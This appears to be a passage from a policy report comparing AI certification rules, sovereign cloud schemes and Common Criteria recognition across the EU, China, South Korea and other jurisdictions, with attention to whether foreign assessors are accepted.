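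The Act has two groups of high-risk systems. The first is AI in products that EU law already regulates, such as lifts, toys and medical devices. These systems go through the assessment required by the product's own law, which often involves a notified body. The second is AI used in the eight sensitive areas listed in Annex III: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as welfare and credit, law enforcement, migration, and justice and elections.

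For seven of the eight areas, the provider assesses itself. It checks its quality management, technical documents and design process against the Act, then signs a declaration of conformity. A company that sells software for ranking job applicants therefore doesn't need a notified body to assess it, although a national authority can inspect the system later.

Biometrics is the exception. A provider of a face-matching system can assess itself only if it has fully applied harmonised standards (European standards that the Commission has accepted as a way to meet the Act) or equivalent specifications from the Commission. Otherwise, including when no such standards exist, it needs a notified body. If police, immigration or asylum authorities or EU institutions will use the system, a public supervisory authority takes the notified body's place.

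EU law lets a company in Seoul approve its own software for deciding who gets welfare benefits in Spain, but it doesn't let an experienced, accredited laboratory in Seoul certify another company's face-matching system for the Spanish government. The EU has reasons for this, since a notified body, unlike a provider, has legal powers over certificates and must answer to the authority that designated it. Even so, it is odd to accept an assessment from the foreign party with the greater interest in a favourable result and exclude the independent one.

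### A foreign certifier needs an agreement

Article 31 of the Act requires a notified body to be established under the law of a member state. The European Commission's *Article 39* allows a certifier established in a non-EU country to do a notified body's work if that country has an agreement with the EU and the certifier meets the requirements of Article 31 or ensures an equivalent level of compliance.

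Foreign assessors therefore need an agreement between governments as well as competence and accreditation. Recital 127, part of the Act's introductory explanation, sets out the policy behind this requirement. It commits the EU to making recognition easier, wherever the certifier is based, in line with its WTO obligations, and calls for the Commission to actively pursue mutual recognition agreements.

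The EU already has such agreements with several countries, including Australia, Canada, Japan and Switzerland, but they list particular product sectors. Most are much older than the AI Act, and none appears to cover it. The Australian agreement, for example, covers machinery, but it would probably not allow an Australian certifier to judge the data or the human oversight of an AI system inside a machine unless the EU and Australia negotiated that addition.

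Earlier negotiations suggest that an agreement on AI will be slow to come. The 1998 device agreement never started, and the Swiss one lapsed. An AI agreement would face similar politics, and the two sides would first need to agree on what a competent AI assessor does.

Large certifiers don't have to wait, because the rule is about legal establishment and a foreign group can set up or use a European subsidiary, as BSI does in the Netherlands for medical devices. A notified body can also subcontract particular tasks if the provider consents and the body takes full responsibility for them. The Commission's general guidance on product rules also lets notified bodies have staff and activities outside the EU. A laboratory in Toronto could therefore run the tests on a face-matching system while a Dutch company reviewed them and signed the certificate. The rule instead shuts out small specialist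 laboratories with no European partner, and some of the best AI testers are small specialists.

There may turn out to be too few notified bodies of any nationality. Certifiers must recruit people who understand AI and must pass their national authority's assessment before they can earn anything from this work, and the market is mostly biometrics and regulated products.

### The Digital Omnibus

The EU has since postponed that market. In November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments to the Act, after the standards had fallen behind schedule and some member states had been slow to name their authorities. The amendments are now law and are included in the Commission's consolidated text of July 2026.

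| High-risk systems | Original start | New start |
|---|---|---|
| The eight sensitive areas, including biometrics | August 2026 | December 2027 |
| AI in products that EU law already regulates | August 2027 | August 2028 |

The Commission also wanted to let certifiers that assess both ordinary products and AI submit a single application for designation. That would help bodies already working under EU product law, which are the most likely candidates.

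The delay gives certifiers more time to prepare but reduces their incentive to, since clients won't need certificates for at least another year. It also gives foreign governments an opportunity, because an agreement concluded by the end of 2027 could let their certifiers in before European ones have taken the whole market. But if negotiations take as long as earlier ones did, those governments would need to have started already.

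Ordinary European procurement law is somewhat more open. Under the 2014 directive on public procurement, a buyer that asks for a certificate from a particular certifier must also accept certificates from equivalent ones. A German ministry could not insist on a German certifier of management systems if a Polish one was equivalent. The directive defines certifiers by reference to the EU's own accreditation rules, so a Canadian certifier has a weaker claim. A supplier that could not get the right certificate in time, through no fault of its own, can offer other proof, such as a technical file from the manufacturer.

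### China: the regulator has the last word

China's Interim Measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. Companies that use AI only internally are exempt. A provider whose service could influence public opinion must complete a security assessment and file its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator.

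A technical document from February 2024 describes the assessment in unusual detail. It lists 31 risks, starting with content that violates "core socialist values", followed by discrimination, commercial violations and infringements of people's rights. The assessor manually checks a sample of at least 4,000 items of training data, at least 96% of which must be acceptable. The assessor then asks the model questions from a bank of at least 2,000, and at least 90% of the sampled answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a set of questions it should refuse, and no more than 5% of a set it should answer. A national standard based on this document took effect in November 2025.

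The provider can do all this itself or hire an outside assessor. The CAC's provincial office, which can put its own questions to the service, then reviews the file and sends it to Beijing. By the end of 2024, 302 services had completed the process. An outside assessor's nationality has little effect on the outcome because the state makes the final judgement itself.

Foreign AI faces a higher barrier. Under the 2024 document, a company that builds on someone else's model must use one filed with the regulator, so a Chinese start-up can't simply build a public chatbot on an American model. Some of the separation is the American companies' choice, as OpenAI and Anthropic don't offer their services in mainland China.

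Little of this duplicates European certification. No European certifier checks whether a model respects core socialist values, so a European certificate could not show that it does, and most governments would not want certificates to cover this. The two systems overlap on matters such as discrimination and personal data, where a foreign laboratory's results could in principle be reused, but China has no procedure for accepting them.

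### South Korea: voluntary, with a reward

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. Operators of "high-impact" AI, in fields such as health care, energy and hiring, must manage risks, explain results where they can and keep people in charge. Operators are also supposed to try to have their systems verified or certified in advance, but they don't have to. A foreign company above certain thresholds for revenue or users must appoint a representative in Korea.

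The Act requires public bodies that want to use high-impact AI to give priority to certified products. Certification is therefore valuable to companies that want government contracts, though a company can sell to private hospitals without it.

The Telecommunications Technology Association, a Korean standards and testing body, has certified the trustworthiness of AI since late 2023, using requirements that grew out of government guidelines. It is unclear whether a Korean ministry would give the same priority to a vendor with a European certificate. If officials accept only the Korean scheme, public contracts will in effect require a domestic certifier, even though the law contains no such requirement. If they accept any accredited certifier working to comparable requirements, Korea will have one of the more open systems in the world. A short official notice could settle the matter, and it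 would be cheaper to issue it before vendors have paid for a second assessment.

### What trade law requires

WTO rules differ for governments regulating a market and governments buying for themselves. The Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade covers regulation. Article 6 requires members to accept the results of other members' assessments "whenever possible", even if the procedures differ, once they are satisfied that those procedures give equivalent assurance. Members must consider accreditation to international standards when judging an assessor's competence. The agreement also encourages them to negotiate mutual recognition and to admit foreign certifiers on the same terms as their own.

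Article 6 of the WTO's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade requires members to accept foreign assessment results whenever possible, but the importing country decides whether it is satisfied with them. The agreement also covers only goods, and a chatbot that people use over the internet looks more like a service. The WTO's services agreement lets members recognise each other's certificates but doesn't oblige them to. The EU's trading partners therefore have a reasonable argument under Article 6 for AI inside a lift or a scanner, but a much less certain one for software sold as a subscription.

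The technical barriers agreement does not cover government purchasing. Article 1.4 refers the specifications that governments write for their own needs to a separate treaty, the Agreement on Government Procurement. The United States, the EU, Britain, Japan and South Korea belong to that treaty, but China and India do not. Its members may not prescribe an assessment procedure whose purpose or effect is to create unnecessary obstacles to trade, but they have no general duty to accept foreign certificates.

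Each member also lists which purchases it will open. The American list leaves out several kinds of computing and data services, and GSA could argue that an online AI model is one of them. If that argument held, the treaty would not protect even a British or Japanese model from the foreign-control terms.

The treaty also has a security exception, which lets a government take any action that "it considers necessary" to protect its essential security interests when buying arms or making purchases indispensable for national security or defence. Governments have wide discretion over what is necessary, but less over whether a purchase falls into one of these categories. An intelligence agency choosing an AI analyst could easily rely on the exception, but a parks department buying a chatbot to answer questions about camping permits could not plausibly do so.

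The enforcement rules also favour the buyer. The treaty requires members to let suppliers challenge a breach in a purchase in which they have an interest, but the excluded certifier isn't a supplier in a contract for AI. It has to rely on the vendor to complain. A vendor that does so enters a dispute with a government it wants as a customer, when it could have a local firm repeat the assessment for a fraction of the contract's value.

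## What happened when governments demanded sovereign clouds?

Cloud computing is the closest precedent for AI assurance. A cloud provider rents out computers, storage and software over the internet, so a ministry that uses one depends on machines it doesn't own and staff it doesn't employ, and can't see for itself who has read its data. Three American firms, Amazon Web Services, Microsoft and Google, also cover 65% of the EU market, according to an estimate cited in *EU Cloud Certification at an Impasse* (Eckhardt and Hoffmann, 2025), a study for the German think tank cep.

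Governments buy much of their AI from the companies that sell them cloud services. AWS sells Claude through Amazon Bedrock, Microsoft sells OpenAI's models, and Google sells its own. A ministry that may use only certain clouds is therefore limited to the models those clouds offer, even if other models are certified.

For about a decade, governments have tried to get "sovereign" clouds, which a foreign state can neither read nor switch off. To do so, they have placed restrictions on providers far more often than on assessors.

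### Six national schemes

| Scheme | Who may assess | What must be local | Is another country's approval accepted? |
|---|---|---|---|
| FedRAMP (United States) | Private firms accredited by A2LA, an American accreditor | Data and systems at the highest level must be under US jurisdiction | No |
| SecNumCloud (France) | Assessors approved by ANSSI, the cybersecurity agency, which makes the final decision | Data and the provider's head office must be in the EU, with limits on non-EU ownership | No |
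| C5 (Germany) | Any qualified auditor working to an international auditing standard | Nothing, but the provider must disclose where data is kept and which laws apply | No, though auditors can reuse evidence |
| CSAP (South Korea) | KISA, the state internet security agency, and other Korean bodies the government names | Data and systems | No |
| ISMAP (Japan) | Audit firms registered with the scheme | Nothing, but the provider must disclose exposure to foreign law | No |
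| IRAP (Australia) | Individuals endorsed by the Australian Signals Directorate, who must be citizens | Separate rules cover the hosting of sensitive data | No, though an agency may take it into account |

None of the six governments treats another's approval as equal to its own, though the schemes cover many of the same things, such as access controls and encryption, and draw heavily on the same ISO and NIST documents. AWS advertises support for more than 140 security standards and certifications. A company that size can afford a department to obtain them, but a small European provider can't, so the duplication favours the large companies that some governments hoped to hold back.

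Germany's scheme, C5, is the most open. It relies on the audit profession's own rules to establish who is competent, so the auditor's nationality doesn't matter. One team can gather evidence at the same time for C5 and for SOC 2, the report that American buyers usually request. The buyer then reads and judges the C5 report. Since July 2024, German law has required health providers and insurers that process patient data in the cloud to use services with a C5 report.

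In December 2016, the French and German cybersecurity agencies launched ESCloud, a shared label that built on their national schemes, SecNumCloud and C5. It attracted little interest, and the schemes moved further apart in 2022, when France added protection against foreign law to SecNumCloud.

### How Europe's cloud certificate stalled

The EU hoped to replace these national schemes with one of its own. Under the Cybersecurity Act of 2019, the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, drafts certification schemes, and the Commission adopts them unless a committee of member states blocks the draft. Certificates issued under an adopted scheme are valid in every member state. Eckhardt and Hoffmann point out that national schemes covering the same services lose their effect once an EU scheme applies.

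ENISA published its first draft of the cloud scheme, known as EUCS, in December 2020. Later drafts, which leaked in 2022 and 2023, added conditions for the highest level that closely resembled the French ones. A provider would have had to be headquartered in the EU, keep its data there and be free of non-EU control, so that the data would not be subject to foreign law. An American company could not have met these conditions however good its security was.

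France led the supporters, with Italy and Spain. The opponents included the Netherlands, Sweden and Ireland, as well as American providers and their trade associations. They worried about losing access to the best services and provoking a trade dispute. European industry was divided too. *EUCS and the Future of Cloud Certification* (2025), by Eurosmart, a trade association for the digital security industry, still argued for a "High+" level after the demand had been dropped.

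In March 2024, a new draft of the EU's cloud certification scheme dropped the requirement that providers be immune from foreign law. Instead, they would have to disclose where they kept data and which laws applied to it. Airbus, Deutsche Telekom, Orange and other European companies protested, and a vote due in June did not take place. According to Agence Europe's *Adoption of European Cyber Certification Scheme postponed once again*, the Commission had not yet told member states whether they could add national criteria, particularly on sovereignty. Agence Europe later reported in *Adoption of European cybersecurity certification scheme remains uncertain* that the Commission was still drafting that guidance ahead of the next meeting in July.

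The rule that national schemes must lapse made this dispute much harder to settle. France already had a scheme that gave it the protection it wanted, and a weaker European scheme would normally have replaced it. Other countries didn't want French conditions imposed on them. A common core with room for national annexes might have satisfied both sides, but the Cybersecurity Act was meant to produce a single scheme, and it was unclear how much national variation it allowed. As a result, Europe got neither the sovereignty rules nor the shared technical certificate, which was much less disputed.

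### Moving sovereignty into other laws

The Commission responded on 20 January 2026 by proposing a revised Cybersecurity Act that would base certification on technical criteria and leave out sovereignty as far as possible, according to Clifford Chance's *EU cyber reforms proposed including overhauled Cybersecurity Act* (2026). Cullen International's *Revised Cybersecurity Act CSA2 Changes to the EU cybersecurity certification framework* (2026) noted that the final draft of EUCS was still pending in February.

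The revised Act would still take nationality into account by another route. Jones Day's *EU Cybersecurity Act 2 Advances Amid Member States Concerns Over EU Competence* (2026) explains that the Commission could name countries that pose cybersecurity concerns and classify suppliers they control as high-risk. Those suppliers would lose access to EU funding and public contracts, and critical industries might have to remove equipment they had bought legally. In mobile networks, certifiers could not certify a high-risk supplier's products, according to the European Commission's *Cybersecurity package questions and answers*, so a vendor's origin could bar it from certification.

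Member states prefer the proposal's certification changes to its provisions on suppliers. The Council of the European Union's *Progress report* (2026), dated 22 May, records that they generally welcomed the certification changes and asked for national governments to be more involved. Several governments had reservations about how the Commission would identify high-risk suppliers, and several asked the Council's lawyers whether the proposal had the right legal basis. Ireland took over the negotiations from Cyprus in July.

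The Commission meanwhile started using its buying power. In October 2025 it published a Cloud Sovereignty Framework for a purchase of up to €180 million in cloud services for EU institutions. The framework grades each bidder from 0 to 4 on each of eight objectives, including legal exposure, supply chain and energy use. Buyers could use it to compare degrees of sovereignty, but it was binding only on the bidders.

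On 3 June 2026 the European Commission proposed writing a similar idea into law. Its *Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026) would require public bodies to buy cloud services that meet one of four levels. The proposal puts European providers' share of the EU cloud market at 15% in 2022, down from 29% in 2017, with little change since. Wilson Sonsini's *European Commission Publishes Proposal for Act to Reduce Reliance on Foreign Cloud* (2026) notes that the proposal also covers AI systems hosted and run remotely, which describes most chatbots.

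| Level | Who checks | What must be in the EU | Can a foreign company control the provider? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The provider itself | The provider's establishment, infrastructure and data, unless the buyer agrees otherwise on the last two | Yes, unless its home country makes it report unexploited software flaws to the authorities |
| 2 | An independent auditor | The same, plus subcontractors and staff | Yes, with safeguards against foreign access and disruption |
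| 3 | An independent auditor | The same, and staff must be EU citizens | Only if the Commission has approved its country |
| 4 | An independent auditor | The strictest protection against foreign control | The approval route does not apply |

The European Commission's *Annexes to the Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026) give the details. Inside Global Tech's *The EU Cloud and AI Development Act in Depth* (2026) explains that nearly every provider selling cloud services to the public sector would need level 1. Member states would decide which activities need a higher level, and the Commission expects that most will not need level 3 or 4.

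The proposal would let providers choose their own auditors, who must be independent and competent but need not be European, so a Canadian firm could audit a cloud for the French police. The auditor's report would go to the authority in the provider's home member state, which would have 60 days to assess it. Authorities elsewhere in the EU would then have another 60 days to object, and the Commission would settle any remaining dispute. Recognition would apply in all 27 member states, so a provider would need only one audit. The Commission could later add rules for auditors, possibly including a nationality condition.

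The law also bars a firm from auditing a provider it has audited under it in the previous ten years, which could cause trouble sooner. Read literally, this lets a firm do only one full audit of each provider per decade, although it could also carry out the annual reviews. If three very large providers each needed a new auditor for every full audit, they would soon run out of firms that understand them, and excluding foreign auditors would make the shortage worse.

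A foreign country's companies can be considered for level 3 only if the country has suitable data protection and no power to order providers to disrupt their service. These conditions match the stated security risk. The country must also keep its own cloud market and public contracts open to European providers, which has no bearing on whether its spies can read European data. The Commission evidently wants a trade bargain as well as security. Even without the trade condition, American providers would probably fail, because US sanctions law can oblige them to cut off a customer.

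Peters (2026), writing for CCIA, a trade association whose members include Amazon and Google, argues in *Discriminatory EU Cloud and AI Development Act Risks Severe Market Fragmentation* that the proposal discriminates against foreign firms and risks severely fragmenting the market. Irion and Warso (2026) argue in *The Cloud and AI Development Act Proposal*, published by the think tank Open Future, that the rules are more likely to preserve the status quo than to help European alternatives grow. One of their objections is that the higher levels apply only to activities that help preserve public order. Both criticisms could be right, since a rule can burden foreign firms without helping domestic ones grow.

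The European Parliamentary Research Service's *Cloud and AI development act* (2026) still listed the proposed law as in progress on 18 November. A week earlier, members of the European Parliament had said the law should give Europe more control over essential technology and help its industry grow, according to Euronews' *EU lawmakers seek to boost Europe's cloud and AI infrastructure* (2026).

Until EUCS exists, national certification schemes would count for levels 2 and 3, and a provider in a country without one would have to show that it meets the highest standards in EU law. Two clouds could therefore reach the same European level after different checks. The Commission says work on EUCS will resume, six years after the first draft.

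### American technology under French owners

France set its own policy in 2021 without waiting for the EU. Ministries should put particularly sensitive data only in clouds with SecNumCloud protection or the equivalent. French companies responded by running American technology themselves. Thales, the defence and electronics group, formed S3NS with Google. Orange and Capgemini formed Bleu, which runs Microsoft's software.

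SecNumCloud caps a single non-EU shareholder at 24% of a provider's capital or votes, and all non-EU shareholders together at 39%, according to Forrester's *S3NS Summit Highlights Sovereignty And Trusted Cloud Progress*. Thales holds the majority of S3NS, in which Google is the American partner, and operates the cloud. An American court could order Google to hand over S3NS's data, but Google shouldn't have it.

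S3NS received its qualification on 17 December 2025, more than four years after Thales and Google announced their partnership. It had to meet 276 requirements in 15 areas of security, according to the analyst Patience (2026) in *S3NS & Sovereignty*. Thales' *S3NS receives SecNumCloud qualification* calls this record time for such a wide range of services, and it may well be, since S3NS was setting up a cloud region as well as proving it was secure.

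The qualification covered just over twenty services, while Google sells well over a hundred on its ordinary cloud. Patience reports that the foundations of Vertex AI, Google's platform for building and running AI models, were still on the 18-month roadmap in March 2026, so a French agency that wanted Google's cloud for its AI tools would have waited longest. Companies in insurance, manufacturing, health care and finance still signed up early, according to Thales' *S3NS announces SecNumCloud qualification for PREMI3NS, its trusted cloud offering*.

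The wait also hurt public projects. France had one of the strictest cloud policies in Europe, but in December 2023 its data protection authority, the CNIL, gave three-year approval to a plan to put a medical research database containing patient data on Microsoft's cloud. A government review had found that no provider subject only to European law could meet the project's needs in time, which the CNIL regretted.

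Reliable price comparisons for the French ventures are hard to find, but AWS's government regions in the United States give some idea of what separation costs. American citizens staff these regions, and the list price for a common type of virtual server has been about a quarter higher there than in AWS's ordinary Virginia region. French customers would probably pay at least as much extra, since there are fewer of them to share the cost of a separate region.

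The joint ventures solve the problem of legal orders better than the problem of dependence. S3NS can run its cloud without Google's staff, but it still needs Google's software updates. If the US government banned the export of those updates, the service would keep working for a while, then become steadily less secure and less useful. SecNumCloud can't do much about that unless France writes the software itself.

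### South Korea's lowest tier

South Korea started with a stricter rule and then relaxed it. CSAP, which began in 2016, required providers to keep public-sector customers on physically separate equipment. The big American firms run shared systems and would have had to build a special cloud for Korean agencies, so they stayed out. The US Trade Representative complained for years about this requirement and about rules that favoured Korean encryption.

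In January 2023 the Korean government divided CSAP into three tiers. The lowest tier covers systems that hold only public information and no personal data. A provider at this level may separate public-sector customers from other customers by software instead of hardware, though it must still keep the data in Korea. Korean cloud companies opposed the change, fearing they would lose the one market where they did not have to compete with AWS.

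Microsoft became the first foreign provider to qualify, in December 2024. Google followed in February 2025 and AWS that spring. Almost two years passed between the rule change and the first certificate, even though all three already had data centres in the country. As intended, tiering opened the least sensitive work without changing access to the rest. It is unclear how much business has moved as a result.

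Protecting public contracts doesn't seem to create strong national providers by itself. Korea's competition authority found that AWS had 62% of the Korean cloud market in 2021, five years into CSAP, while Naver, the main domestic rival, had 7%. AWS had lost share since 2019, but much of that went to Microsoft. Korean providers might have done worse without the protected market, but there is no way to test this.

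### What localisation costs and what it protects

The most widely quoted estimate of the cost of keeping data at home comes from ECIPE, a Brussels think tank that favours free trade and gets its base funding from a Swedish free-enterprise foundation. *The Costs of Data Localisation* (2014), by Matthias Bauer and colleagues, scored how strictly seven economies regulated data, estimated how much such rules reduce productivity in industries that rely on data, and put the losses into a standard model of world trade. It estimated that rules already passed or proposed would lower GDP by 0.4% in the EU and 1.7% in Vietnam. If each economy required all its industries to keep data at home, the EU and South Korea would each lose about 1.1% of GDP.

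*Economic Implications of Data Regulation* (2025), a more recent study by the OECD and the World Trade Organization, estimated how data rules affect trade costs between countries and then simulated different regimes. Governments fund both organizations, which exist partly to promote trade. In the simulations, world GDP fell by about 4.5% if every country fully restricted data flows and rose by nearly 1.8% if all of them allowed data to move with safeguards. The safeguards help because people and companies trade more when they trust that their data is protected, so the results are not an argument against regulation.

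Both figures are rough because they depend on turning laws into scores and on assuming that past links between regulation and productivity will hold. The ECIPE study also predates most government use of the cloud. Neither figure includes the benefit of preventing espionage or a service cut-off, which nobody knows how to price. Both describe restrictions on whole economies, so they are little help in estimating the cost of keeping a defence ministry's files in one country.

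Much less research has measured the security benefit. Peter Swire and DeBrae Kennedy-Mayo reviewed the 14 groups of controls in ISO/IEC 27002, a standard catalogue of security measures, and concluded that localisation would weaken 13 of them. For example, a company that can't pool its logs across countries will find it harder to spot an attack that moves between them. Swire works with the Cross-Border Data Forum, which technology companies have helped to fund. The argument is still good, although it is mostly about what could go wrong rather than counts of actual breaches.

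In September 2025, a battery fire at a state data centre in Daejeon halted hundreds of South Korean government systems and destroyed 858 terabytes of civil servants' files that had no backup elsewhere. According to Microsoft, which helped Ukraine move its data and has an interest in telling the story, Ukraine's parliament allowed ministries to use foreign clouds a week before Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022, and Russia then hit a government data centre with a missile. For a country at risk of invasion, keeping all its data at home may be less secure.

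Storing data locally also does little to protect it from foreign legal orders. The American CLOUD Act of 2018 lets US authorities require an American provider to produce data it controls, wherever it is stored. In June 2025 a legal director at Microsoft France told the French Senate that he could not guarantee that French data would never go to American authorities without France's agreement, though he said this had never happened. As with certifiers, ownership matters more than location, so France's limits on shareholding make more sense than simply requiring the use of a data centre in Paris.

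Rules about staff can fail as well. ProPublica reported in July 2025 that Microsoft had used engineers in China to help maintain Pentagon cloud systems. American "digital escorts" with security clearances typed in the engineers' commands, but many lacked the skill to tell whether a command was harmful. The escorts met the nationality requirement, but foreign engineers still had a way in because the arrangement relied on clearances instead of technical skill. Microsoft stopped the practice after the report.

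Recent events have strengthened the fear of a cut-off more than any other argument for sovereignty. Mondaq's *EU's Data Sovereignty Response to US AI Bans* describes the abrupt suspension of a leading American AI model nine days after the Commission published its June proposals. A data centre in Europe would have helped customers who relied on that model only if somebody there also had the right and the ability to keep running it.

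### Replacing a certifier is easier than replacing a cloud

That fear hardly applies to assessors. A foreign cloud service can shut down overnight and halt a ministry's work. If a foreign certifier stops responding, the system it assessed still runs and its report still holds for the version it tested, so the ministry has time to find another certifier. The closest equivalent is a certificate losing its legal force, as Swiss device certificates did in the EU, and the remedy for that is a transition period rather than a national certifier.

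Insisting on a domestic supplier also costs much less for certification than for cloud services. AWS plans to spend €7.8 billion by 2040 on a separate European cloud based in Germany, while a certifier needs an office, a secure network and skilled people, who are scarce but don't cost billions. A domestic certifier requirement therefore looks affordable, so it may spread more easily than the cloud rules did. French agencies noticed the missing services when France restricted clouds, and some obtained exceptions. If a government restricts assessors instead, the vendor pays for the second audit and the ministry notices at most a delay. The vendors most likely to give up are small ones that the ministry has never heard of.

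Governments designing AI assurance can still borrow three things from cloud policy. One is to set requirements by the sensitivity of the work, as Korea and the Commission do, so that a chatbot for camping permits does not need the same assessor as a military intelligence system. Tiers help only if officials don't put everything in the top one, which is tempting because they are blamed more readily for a leak than for a missing service.

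The French arrangement could also work for testing. A specialist laboratory in Toronto could license its test methods to a French-owned firm, whose cleared staff would run them. Nobody would need to build a data centre, and the results would stay in France. The main danger is delay. S3NS took years to qualify, while AI developers release new versions every few months. If the French firm had to seek fresh approval whenever the laboratory changed its tests, the tests it ran would always be out of date.

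In the failed EUCS scheme, the EU tried to use one certificate to settle both whether a cloud was secure and whether a foreign state could control it, which delayed the answer to both questions. AI certifiers should therefore report what they tested, how, and what they found, and leave each government to decide separately whether it trusts the vendor's owners. A Dutch ministry and a French one could then read the same test report and make different purchases.

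Cloud security has had agreed standards for years, and assessors mostly check known controls against a list. Even so, governments built six schemes that don't accept one another's approvals. AI assessors still lack agreed measures, so a government that wants to reject a foreign result will have a respectable technical reason as well as a political one.

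## Has shared recognition of security testing survived political distrust?

Under a scheme called Common Criteria, more than 30 countries accept each other's security evaluations of products such as firewalls and smart cards. For a decade, the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates radio equipment, has let accredited laboratories almost anywhere test phones and routers for the American market. Both arrangements came under strain. Common Criteria kept its members, but they now accept only fairly shallow evaluations from one another. The FCC still requires the same tests, but from December 2028 it will refuse results from China and other countries that have no recognition agreement with the United States.

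### How a Common Criteria evaluation works

In the 1980s the US government judged computer security by its own rulebook, known as the Orange Book, and several European governments then wrote their own. A vendor selling in many countries could face a separate evaluation in each. The governments merged their rules into Common Criteria in the 1990s, and in 1998 Canada, France, Germany, Britain and the United States agreed to recognise each other's certificates. The blog post *as you like it*, by the evaluation laboratory atsec, lists revisions to the arrangement in 2000, 2006 and 2014.

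Suppose a company in Stockholm makes a firewall. It writes a "security target", a document that lists the security functions it claims for the product, and pays a laboratory to check those claims. Sweden's certification body, which is part of its defence procurement agency, supervises the laboratory and issues the certificate. A government therefore backs every certificate, although a private firm usually does the testing.

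The laboratory works at one of seven evaluation assurance levels (EALs), each more demanding than the one below.

| Level | Official description | What the evaluator adds |
|---|---|---|
| EAL1 | Functionally tested | Tests the product against its documentation |
| EAL2 | Structurally tested | Studies the basic design and the developer's own tests, and tries simple attacks |
| EAL3 | Methodically tested and checked | Checks how the developer secures its workplace and controls changes |
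| EAL4 | Methodically designed, tested and reviewed | Reads the detailed design and samples the source code |
| EAL5 | Semiformally designed and tested | Studies a more rigorous design description and tries harder attacks |
| EAL6 | Semiformally verified design and tested | Tests resistance to skilled, well-equipped attackers |
| EAL7 | Formally verified design and tested | Checks a mathematical model of the design |

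A higher level means that the evaluator examined the product more thoroughly, not that the product is better protected. Microsoft's Windows 2000 reached EAL4 in 2002 against requirements that assumed its users were well managed and not hostile, an assumption few people on the internet could make. QIMA's *Common Criteria in 2026* (2026), a testing company's article, likewise says that evaluators check specific functions to a stated depth and do not certify that a product is "secure".

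Each vendor writes its own security target, so two firewalls can both hold EAL4 certificates after evaluations of quite different claims. Protection profiles are meant to prevent this. Each one lists standard security requirements for one type of product and is usually written by a government or a group of buyers. If the Swedish firewall and a Korean one conform to the same profile, a buyer can compare them.

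### Countries that issue and countries that accept

Some members of the Common Criteria Recognition Arrangement, including Sweden, Japan, India and the United States, issue certificates and accept those issued by other members, while the rest only accept them.

A country that wants to issue certificates needs a certification body and competent laboratories. Existing members watch the newcomer certify a product before they admit it as an issuer, and they reassess each issuer at least every five years. Countries that only accept certificates are exempt from these requirements. Common Criteria's *News and Events* announced in August 2025 that Cyprus had joined as a country that only accepts certificates. Britain, a founder, stopped issuing certificates in 2019 and now only accepts them.

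This is an inexpensive way for a small state to get independent evidence. It doesn't build domestic skill, but officials in Cyprus can still read the published security target and ask whether the claims suit their needs. A member may also decline to recognise a foreign certificate when it wants to use the product to protect classified information.

Recognition doesn't oblige anyone to buy a certified product either. In 2020 Spain's certification body certified a Huawei 5G base station at EAL4 with some additions. The United States continued to exclude Huawei because it objected to the company. Members can accept the test result and still reject the vendor, which is one reason disputes over Chinese equipment have not ended the arrangement.

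### Why the members lowered the level in 2014

Until 2014, members accepted each other's certificates up to EAL4. In September 2012 they agreed on the outline of a change, which Common Criteria's *CCRA Vision Statement* says was meant to produce "repeatable, comparable, effective evaluation results".

EAL4 results had not been very comparable, because vendors chose their own claims and reading a design or a sample of source code leaves a lot to the evaluator's judgement. Laboratories also compete for vendors' fees, so vendors had some reason to look for a lenient one. The United States had already begun to require evaluations in its own scheme to follow approved protection profiles, whatever the assurance level.

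The members took up a similar idea. A technical community of vendors, laboratories and government agencies from several countries writes a "collaborative protection profile" for one type of product, such as network devices. The profile sets out the requirements and the tests, so a laboratory in Tokyo should do much the same work as one in Ottawa. All the members supported this, but two objected to the other half of the plan, which limited recognition to EAL2 for any product evaluated without such a profile.

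The limit was adopted in a new arrangement ratified on 8 September 2014, according to *Recognition of CC (Common Criteria) certificates in the context of the CCRA* from Germany's information security agency, BSI (unrelated to the British certifier BSI). The arrangement covers certificates based on collaborative profiles, certificates up to EAL2, and checks on how a vendor fixes flaws. Members continued to recognise certificates issued under the old terms.

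If the Stockholm firm gets an EAL4 certificate today without a collaborative profile, a Japanese ministry is only required to credit the parts that belong to EAL2. The ministry may accept the rest, but the firm can't count on it. Both the firm and buyers who wanted deeper evidence from abroad have therefore lost something.

The members' stated reason for the 2014 change was technical, not mistrust, and it was a good one. Promising to accept any EAL4 certificate meant accepting about 20 national ideas of what a careful reading of source code involves. Corsec's *Updates from ICCC Include CCRA Revisions*, a consultancy's report from the 2013 conference of what were then 26 members, found the mood improving after several difficult years.

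### Europe goes deeper

European governments made their own agreement in the 1990s, called SOG-IS after the committee of senior officials that set it up, and revised it in 2010. They accepted each other's certificates up to EAL4 for ordinary products, and up to EAL7 for smart cards, similar chips and certain hardware devices such as payment terminals. Only countries whose certification bodies had qualified in these specialised areas could issue certificates at the higher levels.

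That kind of trust took constant work beyond the members' peer visits. Laboratories, chip makers and government agencies met in working groups to share new attacks, such as reading a secret key from a chip's power use. They agreed on how to score each attack by the time, skill and equipment it took. A French evaluator and a German one could then try much the same attacks and reach similar verdicts.

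In 2017, researchers led by a team at Masaryk University in the Czech Republic found that chips made by the German company Infineon generated weak encryption keys, even though Germany had certified the chips to a high level. An attacker could work out some of the private keys from the public ones. Estonia had used the chips in roughly 750,000 national identity cards and had to suspend the cards' certificates until their holders updated them.

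Estonia had relied on a foreign certificate and suffered for it, but a domestic certifier would probably not have helped. Estonia has only about 1.3 million people and no chip industry to train evaluators, and the experienced German evaluators had missed the flaw despite having full access. Outside researchers exposed it by studying large numbers of public keys. The episode strengthens the case for publishing more of what evaluators do, since Infineon's method of generating keys had never been open to academic scrutiny.

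The EU has since replaced SOG-IS with the European Common Criteria-based cybersecurity certification scheme (EUCC), which the Commission adopted in January 2024 and which has applied since 27 February 2025. Its two levels, "substantial" and "high", depend mainly on how strong an attacker the product has to resist. Private certifiers can issue "substantial" certificates, but a "high" certificate has to come from a national authority or from a certifier acting with its approval.

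Every EU member state must accept EUCC certificates, including states that never joined SOG-IS, and recognition does not stop at EAL2 as it does under the worldwide arrangement. The EU can manage this because its members share a law and a court, and their regulators review one another. A country outside the EU has none of these, so it needs an agreement with the EU if it wants its own EUCC certificates to count.

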